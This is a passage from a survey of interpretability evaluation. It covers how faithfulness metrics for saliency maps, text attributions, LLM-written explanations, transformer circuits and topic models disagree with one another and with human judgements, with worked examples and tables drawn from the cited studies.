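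Their main metric replaces pixels one at a time, up to 100 of the 1,024, and averages the drop in the classifier's confidence. If the map is good, confidence should fall quickly in the version that starts with the pixels the map ranks most relevant, and slowly in the version that starts with the least relevant.

The two versions gave opposite rankings. When the most relevant pixels were replaced first, either gradient × input or SHAP ranked first, depending on whether the replacement was the dataset's average colour or a random one. Gradient × input multiplies each pixel by the output's sensitivity to it, while SHAP divides the score among the pixels using a formula from game theory. When the least relevant pixels were replaced first, the edge detector ranked first, SHAP third and gradient × input last.

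Tomsett and colleagues found two likely causes. First, an edge map gives low relevance to large patches of even colour, and painting over these patches removes little that the classifier needs. Second, SHAP and gradient × input give negative relevance to pixels that count against the answer, and the least-relevant-first version removes these pixels first. The negative values seemed to hurt the score on images where the classifier was more than 99% confident, which were 59% of all the images. On the 1,600 images where confidence was 80% or less, SHAP and gradient × input both did better than random.

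The researchers also used reliability tests from psychology, treating each image as a rater that ranks the saliency methods. They measured agreement between raters with Krippendorff's α, which is 1 if every image gives the same ranking and 0 if the rankings are random. People often regard values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value in the study was 0.48, and it dropped to 0.37 without the edge detector, which had the most consistent rank. A metric's average over 10,000 images can therefore be very precise but still a poor guide to which method best explains the next image.

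Different methods may really be best for different images, which would explain a low α but can't explain why the ranking changed with the replacement colour. It also doesn't explain why the most-relevant-first version was barely related to another faithfulness metric, which compares each pixel's relevance with the effect of changing that pixel alone. The correlation between the two metrics across images ranged from 0.00 for SHAP maps to 0.34 for maps from the simplest gradient method.

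Tomsett and colleagues present their results as proof that such metrics can be unreliable, and advise researchers to run the same checks on their own models. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) reused two of the tests because there is still no known correct saliency map to compare with.

### Testing metrics against random explanations

Metrics for text have the same problem. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) compares four explanations of how a small network classified the film review "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". One came from LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's behaviour around the input, and another from word omission, which scores each word by how much the output changes without it. Sufficiency ranked word omission first and LIME last. A second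 metric, the fraction of top-ranked words one has to delete before the classification changes, ranked LIME first and word omission last. The two metrics disagreed on the order of five of the six pairs of explanations.

Chan and colleagues proposed deciding which metrics to trust by measuring their diagnosticity, the probability that a metric gives the better score to the more faithful of two explanations. Nobody knows which of two explanations from standard methods is more faithful, so they paired explanations from these methods with random numbers. They used 8,000 pairs for each combination of model (BERT or a simpler convolutional network) and dataset (two of film reviews and one of news).

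| Metric | Diagnosticity, BERT | Diagnosticity, simpler network | Average model runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5 |
| Monotonicity (adding words back, least important first) | 73.3% | 74.9% | 87 |
| Correlation of importance with output | 66.9% | 71.0% | 87 |
| Fraction of words deleted before the answer changes | 67.6% | 64.0% | 39 |
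| Whether deleting the top word changes the answer | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1 |

The last metric scores so low because deleting one word rarely changes the answer, which leaves most pairs tied. Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which did best and take little compute. But even comprehensiveness failed to score the real explanation above random numbers about a quarter of the time. The two recommended metrics are also the ones that disagree in the example with a, b and c. Diagnosticity can't settle which one to believe, because it measures only how often a metric scores a real explanation above a random one, and neither {a} nor {c} is random.

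As a next step, they suggest testing the metrics on a transparent model, such as linear regression, where the right explanation is known and doesn't have to be guessed. But a linear model's score is a sum, so sufficiency and comprehensiveness would always agree on it. We would need a transparent model with interactions between features to learn which metric to trust when the two disagree.

Researchers have kept looking for ways to evaluate the metrics. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) adopted diagnosticity to compare metrics, again because the correct rationales weren't known. In *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023) introduced MetaQuantus, a tool for identifying reliable metrics. In *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023) compared faithfulness metrics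 on classifiers for tabular data. They found that the metrics disagree, leaving users unsure how to choose the most faithful explanation.

### Explanations written by language models

A language model can also explain its answer in ordinary sentences. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl et al., 2026) applied two faithfulness metrics to such explanations from four models released in 2024: GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B and Mistral-7B. On 310 commonsense questions from the ECQA dataset, the metrics disagreed about whether an explanation was faithful in 48.3% of cases on average. The rate ranged from 35.8% for Mistral-7B to 54.2% for Llama-3.3-70B. The average over six datasets was 50.4%.

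The first metric averages three checks:

- The model writes questions based on the explanation, and the metric counts how many the explanation can answer.
- The model rewrites the explanation to support a different answer, and the metric records whether the model's own answer then changes.
- The model names the five words that mattered most, and the metric tests whether the model notices that it lacks information once those words are gone.

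The second metric is similar to using the middle check alone. The model makes the smallest edit that would support a different answer, and the explanation counts as faithful if the model then switches to that answer. The two metrics disagreed about half the time even though both use a similar check.

Part of the disagreement comes from how Dhaini and colleagues made the metrics comparable. The first metric gives a number from 0 to 1, and the second gives only yes or no. They therefore counted an explanation as faithful on the first if its score reached the 75th percentile for its dataset. This was meant to select the top quarter, but 131 of Llama-3.3-70B's 310 explanations, or 42%, passed the first metric and failed the second. Well over a quarter must therefore have passed the first, presumably because many scores tied at the cutoff. A different cutoff would give a different rate of disagreement.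 Two coin flips would also disagree about half the time, although the exact chance level for these metrics depends on how many explanations each accepts.

The choice of metric can greatly affect accuracy when explanations are used in prompts. Dhaini and colleagues put six explained examples into each model's prompt and measured its accuracy on other questions. For Mistral-7B on school mathematics problems, choosing the examples whose explanations scored highest on the first metric lowered accuracy by 5.7 percentage points compared with a random choice, while choosing by the second metric lowered it by 40.5 points. For Llama-3.3-70B, choosing by the first metric raised accuracy by 35 points and choosing by the second raised it by 37.1.

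It's also doubtful that either metric measures faithfulness in the sense used here. If a model changes its answer when it is given an edited explanation, that shows its answer depends on the supplied text. This could happen even if the original explanation had nothing to do with how the model first reached its answer. Dhaini and colleagues accept that the metrics don't directly reveal a model's hidden reasoning, and they advise against treating any single metric as the truth.

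### Disagreement between methods

The phrase "disagreement problem" more often refers to explanation methods contradicting one another. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues) studied how often this happens and what practitioners do about it. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a neural network predicts that a patient has diabetes. A gradient method ranked a score for family history as the most important input. SHAP ranked glucose first and had the patient's body mass index counting against the diagnosis, while two other methods had it counting in favour.

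When explanation methods disagree, a valid metric could pick the best explanation, but if metrics disagree too, the means of choosing is also in dispute. Krishna and colleagues found that practitioners had no consistent way to resolve conflicts between methods, and called for principled evaluation metrics. But Tomsett, Chan and Barr, each with colleagues, found conflicts between metrics, so a user who adopts several may face a second disagreement on top of the first.

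Some researchers study the contradictions instead of removing them. *XALIGN* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues, 2026) displays the results of three attribution methods next to the same model's decision rules, so that experts can check conflicts against their knowledge of the subject. This may help them notice a suspicious prediction, but it doesn't show which explanation is faithful.

### Metrics that ignore which model they are explaining

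Krishna and colleagues measured disagreement between methods by comparing two attributions on measures such as the share of top features they have in common, or the share that also have the same sign or the same rank. Other researchers turn these comparisons into quality metrics by treating one of the two attributions as the correct answer, usually the coefficients when the model is linear.

Rawal and colleagues object that such metrics can give the same result no matter which of several equally accurate models is being explained. Statisticians call a group of such models a Rashomon set. Suppose one model predicts 0.7X₁ + 0.3X₂ and another predicts 0.5X₁ + 0.3X₂, and the two make nearly the same predictions on real data. Any explanation that gives both features positive importance and ranks X₁ first gets the same score for both models, whether it rates X₁ as slightly more important than X₂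 or a hundred times more important.

This example shows that the metrics are coarse, but it isn't very damaging, since both models do rely more on X₁. The objection is stronger when people supply the correct answer. Image researchers often count a saliency map as good if it highlights the object in the picture. Two classifiers may recognise boats equally well, one from the hull and the other from the water around it. A map of the hull would score well in both cases, even though it is false for the second classifier, so the scores would not help an auditor choose between the two.

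### Inputs unlike any the model has seen

Removal-based metrics such as comprehensiveness do depend on the model, but they test it on unnatural inputs. Deleting half the words of a review leaves text that no reviewer would write. The model's score may drop because it lost important evidence, or because it has never seen such text and behaves erratically. Chan and colleagues point out that BERT's representation of each word depends on all the others, so deleting a few words changes the context for the rest. Metrics that delete words until the prediction changes have a further bias. If a model predicts "negative" for an empty input, deleting words from a negative review may never change the prediction, however good the explanation is.

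Choosing a less disruptive replacement for the missing features can help, but Tomsett and colleagues note that nobody can know in advance which replacement will keep an image natural. One alternative is to retrain the classifier on the altered images, so that they resemble its training data. If the explanations identified the important pixels, the retrained classifier should be much less accurate. But retraining takes a lot of computation, and it scores an explanation method as a whole, so it can't show whether a particular explanation is faithful.

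Dishonest developers can exploit the same weakness. Rawal and colleagues describe an attack in which a model discriminates against real applicants but not on the artificial inputs that explanation methods generate. The methods then produce a false explanation, and metrics that use similar inputs rate it highly. Even without an attacker, the choice of inputs can determine which explanation method scores best. Rawal and colleagues say that a popular removal-based metric can give either SHAP or LIME a perfect score, depending on how its changes to the input are defined.

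The paper's own metric, AXE, uses only real data. It takes the n features that an explanation rates as most important, finds the cases in the dataset that are most similar on those features alone, and checks whether the model's predictions for those cases match the prediction under study. It detected the attack every time. But AXE measures whether features predict the model's output, not whether the model uses them. If income and postcode were perfectly correlated in the data and a model used only income, an explanation that named postcode would score as well as one that named income. Telling them apart would require changing one feature without the other, which AXE doesn't do because it avoids unnatural inputs.

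### A metric as three choices

Shanklin and colleagues offer a way to describe what all these metrics do differently. They write the faithfulness of an explanation e, for a model with score s and an input x, as

Faith(e; x, s) = A[ℓ(ω; s)], with ω drawn from ν

The first choice, ν, determines which altered inputs are compared with the original. The second, the assessment rule ℓ, determines what counts as a good response from the model in each comparison. The third, the aggregation A, combines the results into one number, usually by averaging. Eight existing metrics can be rebuilt in this form without changing how they rank explanations.

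| Family | Metric | What a faithful explanation should do |
|---|---|---|
| Correspondence | Infidelity | Predict the size of each change in score |
| Correspondence | Faithfulness correlation | Give larger totals to groups of features whose replacement lowers the score more |
| Dependence | Comprehensiveness | Name features whose removal lowers the score |
| Dependence | Area over the perturbation curve | Rank features so that removing them in order lowers the score fast |
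| Dependence | Prediction gap on important features | Name features whose disturbance moves the score in either direction |
| Retained support and invariance | Sufficiency | Name features that keep the score high by themselves |
| Retained support and invariance | Insertion | Rank features so that restoring them in order raises the score fast |
| Retained support and invariance | Prediction gap on unimportant features | Leave out only features whose disturbance hardly matters |

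The area over the perturbation curve is the pixel-replacement metric from the saliency study, in its most-relevant-first version.

On this view, the problem starts with the explanations, which can be interpreted in more than one way. A reader could take the rationale {a} to mean that the decision depended on a, or that a was enough to support it. In the example with a, b and c, the first claim is false and the second is largely true. Comprehensiveness tests the first and sufficiency tests the second. Shanklin and colleagues therefore see most of the disagreement as a question of how to specify faithfulness for a given purpose, not as a dispute about the concept or as measurement error.

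This account fits the toy examples very well but the experiments less completely. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness test different claims, but changing the replacement colour in a saliency metric doesn't obviously test a different claim that anyone wanted to make. Shanklin and colleagues allow that some choices, including the reference used for removed features, could count as either specification or measurement, depending on the setting. The framework also covers only metrics that compare a fixed model's scores on different inputs, so it doesn't cover retraining.

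### Reasons for refusing a loan

If the right metric depends on the purpose, a specific purpose should narrow the choice. Shanklin and colleagues test this on credit decisions. In the United States, a lender that refuses an application must tell the applicant the "principal reasons", and official guidance requires these reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender considered. Congress wanted these notices to discourage discrimination and help applicants improve their record or correct errors in it.

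Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a way to choose the reasons given in the notice when a machine-learning model makes the decision. It compares the applicant with a reference profile that the lender would approve, and divides the difference in score among the factors. It switches the factors one at a time from the reference values to the applicant's, and averages each factor's effect over every possible order. The notice then names the factors with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues prove that this amounts to picking the notice that scores best on a version of faithfulness correlation.

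In their example, four factors count against an applicant. A short credit history and high utilisation (using much of the available credit) together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect without the other. A past delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. When the factors are switched one at a time, whichever of history and utilisation comes second gets credit for the whole 4. Each comes second in half of the orders, so each gets a share of 2. A notice with room for two reasons therefore lists delinquency and inquiries, which have the largest shares.

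But correcting either history or utilisation alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the utilisation figure were a mistake in the applicant's file, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness disagree about this case too. The four factors add 9.5 in total, and one can compare the bank's notice with one that names utilisation and delinquency:

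| Reasons in the notice | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Delinquency and inquiries | 4 | 5.5 |
| Utilisation and delinquency | 6.5 | 7 |

The bank's notice scores higher on sufficiency because its two factors raise the risk on their own, but the alternative scores higher on comprehensiveness because correcting its two factors would help the applicant more.

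The legal setting helps with the choice of reference profile. A notice explains why the lender refused an application instead of approving it, so Shanklin and colleagues argue for comparing the applicant with someone who only just qualified. One of the two example methods in the official guidance does roughly this, using the average among applicants at or slightly above the passing score. The bank's procedure would allow such a reference, but its published illustration uses a much stronger profile, at the favourable 75th percentile on every factor. The guidance doesn't settle the choice, because its other example uses the average of all applicants and it doesn't require any single method.

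The setting doesn't determine how to treat joint effects. Splitting them avoids counting the same 4 points twice, which is a good reason to do it if "principal reasons" means the factors with the largest shares of responsibility. The regulations don't define the phrase that way or require lenders to say how much each factor mattered. The aim of helping applicants find errors supports ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone. But that rule fails when a penalty applies if either of two factors is bad, as with a and b in the earlier example. If both are bad, correcting one would change nothing, so both would score zero and the applicant might never hear about the penalty. Shanklin and colleagues don't propose a rule that handles both cases. A lender could defend its reference profile by citing the purpose of the notice, but it would need a separate argument for how it divides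 joint effects.

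## Circuit metrics that prefer the worse account of a model's behaviour

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers propose as the mechanism behind one behaviour. The best-studied example comes from GPT-2 small, an early language model. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", the model predicts "Mary". This task is called indirect object identification (IOI). Attention heads are components that move information between words, and the published circuit consists of the heads that supposedly produce this answer.

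To score a circuit's faithfulness, researchers run the model on a prompt, keep the signals inside the circuit, and replace those outside it. If the output stays close to the intact model's, the circuit counts as faithful. Removal-based metrics for input attributions do much the same with words and pixels, but here the changes are inside the network. There are three common replacements:

- Resampling uses activations that the model computed on another prompt, called the donor.
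- Mean ablation uses activations averaged over many prompts.
- Zero ablation uses zeros.

The IOI circuit's discoverers reported that it recovered 87% of the model's logit difference, the gap between the raw scores (logits) of the right and wrong names. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested the same circuit with other replacements and other choices of what to replace, such as single connections instead of whole heads. Some combinations gave percentages above 100%, and others gave percentages below 0%, meaning that the circuit gave the wrong name the higher logit. Computing a percentage for each prompt and then averaging also gave a much higher result than averaging the logit differences first.

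Some of these choices change what is being tested. Mean ablation preserves whatever is constant across the prompts, including the information that a name should come next, so it tests only how the circuit picks the name. Zero ablation deletes that constant information. But if the choice of replacement raised or lowered every circuit's score by the same amount, it wouldn't affect which circuit scored highest.

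### Three scores and a test of their rankings

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether faithfulness scores pick the better of two circuits of equal size. Their main score uses the KL divergence, the measure of distance between distributions that also appears in the training of variational autoencoders:

F(S) = −E[KL(p_M(·|x) ‖ p_S(·|x))]

Here p_M(·|x) is the intact model's distribution over outputs for prompt x, and p_S(·|x) is the distribution when everything outside circuit S has been replaced. The best possible score is 0.

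They also used two scores that depend on the correct answers. The logit-difference score is the average logit of the correct answers minus the average logit of the other allowed answers. The probability-difference score is the total probability of the correct answers minus the total probability of the other allowed answers. Both scores are higher when a circuit favours the correct answers, even where the model is wrong, whereas KL measures how closely the circuit matches the model, including its mistakes.

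Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) point out in *MIB*, a benchmark for such methods, that researchers use the word "faithfulness" for both goals. They split it into two metrics based on f, the share of the model's logit difference that a circuit recovers. The first averages f over circuits of different sizes, and higher is better. The second averages the distance between f and 1, and lower is better. If one discovery method's circuits have an f of 1.3 at every size and another's have 0.9, the method with 1.3 scores better on the first metric but worse on the second, where its average distance is 0.3 and the other's is 0.1.

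Geng and colleagues started from published circuits for four tasks: IOI, Greater-Than (completing a year so that it is later than the one in the prompt), writing acronyms, and completing Python documentation. They added ten tasks from InterpBench, a set of small models built to contain a known mechanism. They made alternative circuits by replacing between one component and 75% of the circuit with the same number of components from outside it. Equal size matters because a larger circuit might do better just by keeping more of the model.

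They computed the faithfulness scores on 100 validation prompts. On 100 separate test prompts, they measured how often each circuit gave the same answer as the intact model:

Q(S) = the share of test answers on which S, under resampling, matches the intact model

Each test prompt had three donors, the same ones for every circuit. On Greater-Than alone, Q counted any later year as correct, whatever the model had answered. A faithfulness score misranks a pair of circuits if it is higher for the circuit with the lower Q. The table gives KL's misranking rates for pairs of edited circuits, with ties counted as not misranked. The numbers in brackets are the average loss in Q, in percentage points, from choosing by KL in the misranked pairs.

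| Task | Resampling | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 6.1% (2.8) | 24.7% (6.3) | 19.5% (15.0) |
| Greater-Than | 4.4% (1.2) | 6.2% (1.1) | 53.4% (25.5) |
| Python documentation | 5.6% (1.5) | 12.7% (3.6) | 18.6% (5.5) |
| Acronyms | 7.8% (4.0) | 20.2% (15.7) | 33.8% (25.5) |

On Greater-Than, KL with zero ablation preferred the worse of two circuits more than half the time. But when Geng and colleagues compared the published IOI circuit with edited versions of it, KL misranked only 3.9% of pairs under zero ablation, compared with 33.9% under mean ablation.

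On the InterpBench tasks, the misranking rate for pairs of edited circuits under resampling ranged from 0.7% to 16.3%. Large errors occurred even when the true mechanism was known. On one task, zero ablation misranked 71.7% of comparisons between the known mechanism and an edited circuit, and the higher-scoring circuit was on average 61 points worse on Q.

### Circuits found by automated methods

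Random edits can produce circuits that no researcher would propose, so Geng and colleagues also ran four popular discovery methods 30 times each on every task. EAP and EAP-IG estimate each connection's importance from gradients. ACDC tests connections one by one and removes those with little effect on the output. Edge-SP uses optimisation to learn which connections to keep.

On the four tasks with published circuits, KL under resampling misranked 13.2% of the pairs found by Edge-SP, 15.9% of those found by EAP, 20.6% by ACDC and 24.4% by EAP-IG. Most of the misranked pairs were nearly tied, with a median difference in Q of 0.67 points, or two answers out of 300 on a task with one answer per prompt. Only 36 of the 959 differed by 5 points or more. Geng and colleagues counted a pair as misranked however small the difference, so chance variation in Q probably explains some of the misrankings.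 Errors were more serious under zero ablation, where 506 of the 2,192 misranked pairs differed by at least 5 points.

### When all three scores agree on the worse circuit

Computing several scores does not always catch these errors. Geng and colleagues made 15,948 comparisons of the discovered circuits on the same four tasks, counting each pair once for each type of replacement. In 1,354 of them, KL, logit difference and probability difference all ranked the worse circuit higher. In 144 of those, the worse circuit was at least 5 points behind on Q.

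Among comparisons where the two circuits differed on Q, KL alone was wrong 34% of the time, but when all three scores agreed on a winner, they were wrong 21% of the time. Still, all three were wrong together far more often than the roughly 500 times expected if each had made the same number of errors independently.

Unanimous verdicts were more reliable for the edited circuits, which varied more in quality. About 7% of the unanimous verdicts on edited circuits were wrong across the four tasks, but 2,378 of those 5,809 errors involved a loss of at least 5 points.

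The overlap makes sense because Geng and colleagues computed all three scores from the same runs. If replacing the outside signals makes a bad circuit look good in a run, every score based on that run can contain the same error, so the scores can agree and still be wrong.

### How replaced signals change the parts that remain

Geng and colleagues call the underlying problem context distortion. The components inside a circuit still compute as usual, but some of their inputs are replacements, so their outputs may differ from those in the intact model. These replacements can disrupt one circuit more than another, and the less disrupted circuit may not be the one that better reproduces the model's behaviour.

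Resampling can create unrealistic combinations of activations, although it seems safer than using zeros because the model really did produce each replacement value. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show this with a simple example. Suppose two neurons' natural activations always lie within a circle of radius 1. Taking the first neuron's value from (1, 0) and the second's from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, about 1.41 from its centre. This is harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but harmful if the unusual combination activates a normally dormant pathway, which may then produce the expected output for the wrong reason.

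Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, measured how later components react when an earlier signal changes. They studied four language models judging whether statements were true, and found one or two neurons in each model that carried over half of the effect on the verdict. They then varied those neurons' signal by a dose λ. A dose of +1 is the normal activation, −1 is the activation on a matching statement with the opposite answer, and 0 is halfway between. A later component's contribution to the verdict roughly followed a straight line:

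E(λ) = own + γλ

Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero. Ahmad and colleagues call the 52 with negative slopes counterweights. For example, a counterweight with own = 1 and γ = −2 contributes −1 in the intact model, which works against the correct verdict, but +1 at a dose of 0, which supports it. A circuit that keeps this component but leaves out the neurons it opposes could therefore get support for the correct verdict during testing that it wouldn't get in normal use.

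The usual replacements also amount to doses, but researchers don't control their size. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on the matching false one. Replacing it with 2 is a dose of 0, and swapping in the false statement's activation is a dose of −1. Replacing it with zero is a larger dose, −2. Ahmad and colleagues found that the straight line holds only between +1 and −1, so the effect of a −2 dose is harder to predict.

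Some components matter mainly after others are removed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) compares two ways of ranking heads in GPT-2 small, using eight known backup heads as the test. Ranking heads by the effect of removing each one from the intact model placed a backup head above a non-backup head about 60% of the time, where chance is 50%. Ranking them by how much their importance grew after three main heads were removed raised this to 94%.

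To test whether context distortion caused the misrankings, Geng and colleagues selected 100 misranked pairs of discovered or published circuits. They restored some of the intact model's signals outside the circuits, left the circuits unchanged, and checked whether KL now ranked the better circuit higher. This worked for 96 of the 100 pairs, on both the validation and the test prompts. It worked for 49 of the 50 pairs misranked under resampling. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups of outside connections, typically a single group, was enough.

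This is good evidence that the replaced signals contributed to the errors. But the search allowed up to 50 attempts per pair, and Geng and colleagues ran no matched random controls. They also searched only misranked pairs, so we don't know how often similar restorations would turn a correct ranking into a wrong one. The result doesn't show that context distortion explains 96% of misrankings in general.

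### How far Q can be trusted

All of these results treat Q as the correct ranking, but Q also relies on resampling. Signals are replaced on the test prompts just as they are on the validation prompts, so Q can be distorted in the same way. Measuring Q with resampling also favours resampling scores over the others. If Geng and colleagues had measured Q under zero ablation, zero-ablation scores would probably have looked better and resampling scores worse. The 53.4% figure for Greater-Than shows that the two procedures disagree, but we would need a separate reason to trust resampling before calling the zero-ablation score wrong. This objection doesn't apply to the errors within resampling, but among the discovered circuits those errors are mostly near ties.

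KL and Q can also disagree without any distortion. Suppose the intact model gives two answers probabilities of 51% and 49%. A circuit that gives them 49% and 51% changes the model's answer, although the KL divergence is only about 0.0008. If the model is instead 95% sure of its answer and another circuit lowers this to 55%, the answer stays the same, so Q is a perfect match, but the divergence is about 0.41. Someone who cares about the model's confidence could reasonably prefer KL in both cases.

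Q does detect serious damage. On nine of the ten InterpBench tasks, the known mechanism scored at least 97%, and Q fell sharply as more of the mechanism was replaced. On the tenth, circuits with 75% of their connections replaced still scored about 90%. The published circuit for Python documentation scored only 34%, so a "better" circuit on that task may still be a poor account of the model.

It is less clear that Q can distinguish the right mechanism from other circuits that score well. On nine of the ten InterpBench tasks, circuits found by EAP-IG had a higher average Q than the known mechanism, and on the tenth both scored 100%. This doesn't prove that the EAP-IG circuits were wrong. InterpBench tests whole components, so Geng and colleagues kept every outgoing connection of each component in the known mechanism, which turned one mechanism with 30 listed connections into a circuit of 587.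 An EAP-IG circuit of the same size could contain all 30 and differ only in the rest.

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found that keeping every outgoing connection raised circuits' accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the connections that the discovery method had selected. Geng and colleagues had a good reason to keep every outgoing connection, since doing so reproduced the benchmark's own results almost exactly, but it makes the reference circuit an imprecise guide to which connections matter.

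Bayat Makou and colleagues also give a reason to judge circuits by behaviour instead of connections. They extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five models, some using common words and others using rare words. The circuits had different connections, but those found with one set of words generally worked on the others, and in further tests the researchers found no reliable sign that the circuits computed anything different. If several circuits implement the same computation, a metric shouldn't penalise all but one of them.

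But circuits with identical outputs can support incompatible explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They checked every possible circuit in the network and found 85 that reproduced its answers perfectly. On average, each could be read as a system of logic gates in more than 500 ways. A measure of output agreement like Q would give all 85 a perfect score. The network is far simpler than a language model, but there is no obvious reason the problem should disappear at larger scale. Geng and colleagues accept the general point and say their results concern behaviour, not the identity of the mechanism.

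For some purposes, it may not matter which mechanism the model uses. A researcher who wants to shrink a model by deleting everything outside a circuit can measure how well the smaller model works. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a paper on a software toolkit for circuits, recommends such direct tests. In its experiments, the correlation between one faithfulness score and performance after pruning changed sign from task to task and was significantly negative in one setting.

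When the mechanism does matter, researchers can use models with known circuits and score how well a method recovers the right connections, as Mueller and colleagues do for one IOI model. This avoids relying on output agreement, but researchers must still decide what belongs in the circuit. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny transformer compiled from a program that computes what fraction of the characters so far are "x". One of its connections carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every prompt. Resampling leaves that information unchanged, so a circuit tested this way can leave the connection out. Zero ablation destroys the information, so a circuit tested that way must include the connection. Three discovery methods based on resampling had seemed to fall short because earlier researchers had defined the correct circuit using zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues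 defined it using resampling, all three methods recovered it perfectly.

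## Topic models and image networks on which people and automatic scores differ

Interpretability should help people understand models, so an obvious way to check an automatic metric is to compare its scores with the results of tests on people. Researchers have done this on a large scale for topic models, which find themes in text, and for image classifiers. In both fields, automatic scores and tests with people have ranked whole models differently, and sometimes two tests with people have also ranked them differently.

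A topic model learns a set of topics from a collection of unlabeled documents. Each topic is a probability distribution over words, and each document is a mixture of topics. Users usually see only a topic's most probable words, such as "artist, exhibition, gallery, museum, painting", and work out the theme from them.

### Finding the word that doesn't belong

In the 2000s, researchers mostly compared topic models by held-out likelihood, the probability a model gives to the words of documents it wasn't trained on. This doesn't measure whether the topics make sense to a reader.

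*Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) introduced a test called word intrusion. A participant sees six words in random order. Five are a topic's most probable words, and the sixth is an intruder, which is improbable in that topic but probable in another. In the list "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow", most people pick "apple". The score is the share of people who find the intruder, which is about one in six when a topic's words have nothing in common and people have to guess. One topic from the study contained "committee, legislation, proposal, republican, taxis". Seven of the eight participants chose "taxis", a word the model had put in the topic, so at most one found the real intruder.

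Chang and colleagues compared three kinds of topic model. Probabilistic latent semantic indexing (pLSI) fits each document's mixture of topics separately. Latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA) assumes all the mixtures come from one distribution, in which topics are nearly independent. The correlated topic model (CTM) allows some topics to occur together more often than others. The researchers trained each kind with 50, 100 and 150 topics on 8,447 *New York Times* articles and on 10,000 Wikipedia articles, and recruited eight online workers for each test.

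CTM had the best held-out likelihood in three of the six combinations of corpus and number of topics, LDA in two and pLSI in one. CTM also did best in five of the six on a second measure of prediction, which was how highly a model ranked the words that appeared. But in the word-intrusion test, LDA usually came first and CTM last. Across the models, higher likelihood tended to go with lower human accuracy.

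In a second test, people read the start of an article and picked which of four topics the model had not assigned to it. LDA and pLSI generally beat CTM here too. The score was the average of log(θ_true/θ_chosen), where θ_true is the share of the document that the model gives to the real intruder and θ_chosen is the share it gives to the topic the person picked. The best possible score is 0, but a model that gives every topic nearly the same share also scores close to 0, whatever people pick. *An Automatic Approach for Document-level Topic Model Evaluation* (2017) demonstrated this flaw with such a model.

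The word-intrusion test may also have been unfair to CTM. Chang and colleagues suggest that some of its intruders came from topics closely correlated with the one being tested, which would make them hard to spot. If so, CTM scored low partly because its questions were harder, and its topics may be clearer than its scores imply.

### Coherence scores and claims of progress

Tests with people are slow and expensive, so researchers looked for a formula that would predict the results. They settled on normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), which is high when a topic's top words tend to appear near each other in a large reference corpus. For two words,

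NPMI = log[P(w₁, w₂) / (P(w₁)P(w₂))] / −log P(w₁, w₂)

Here P(w₁, w₂) is the probability that both words appear in the same short stretch of text, often ten words long. NPMI is 0 if the words occur independently and 1 if they only ever occur together. If each word appears in 1% of stretches and both appear in 0.5%, NPMI is about 0.74. A topic's score combines the values for every pair of its top words.

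Early studies found that NPMI correlated with human judgements, but they used classical models such as LDA. *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (Hoyle, Goel and colleagues, 2021) surveyed forty papers that introduced neural topic models. All forty claimed more coherent topics than earlier models, but none had tested this systematically with people.

Hoyle and colleagues then compared LDA with two neural models, D-VAE and ETM. Each model produced 50 topics from Wikipedia and 50 from the *New York Times*. At least fifteen people did the word-intrusion test for each topic, and at least fifteen rated on a three-point scale how well its words went together.

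D-VAE scored clearly highest on NPMI, and LDA was clearly second. The models' scores were much closer together when people evaluated them, with average accuracy between 0.7 and 0.8 on word intrusion and average ratings between 2.5 and 2.8. D-VAE did better than LDA on word intrusion, but LDA did better on ratings.

To estimate how often a coherence score wrongly favors one model, the researchers repeatedly drew two random sets of 50 topics from the pool of 150 and treated them as the output of two models. When NPMI showed a significant difference between the sets, people's scores showed no meaningful difference in 31% to 48% of cases, depending on the corpus and the human test. For a similar metric called C_v, the range was 19% to 45%. When NPMI showed no significant difference, people's scores differed in 47% to 78% of cases. This is a hard test because random sets from one pool are fairly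 similar. The error rates might be lower for models that differ a lot.

These results show that a higher NPMI was weak evidence for the improvement all forty papers claimed, but they don't show that neural topic models are worse than LDA.

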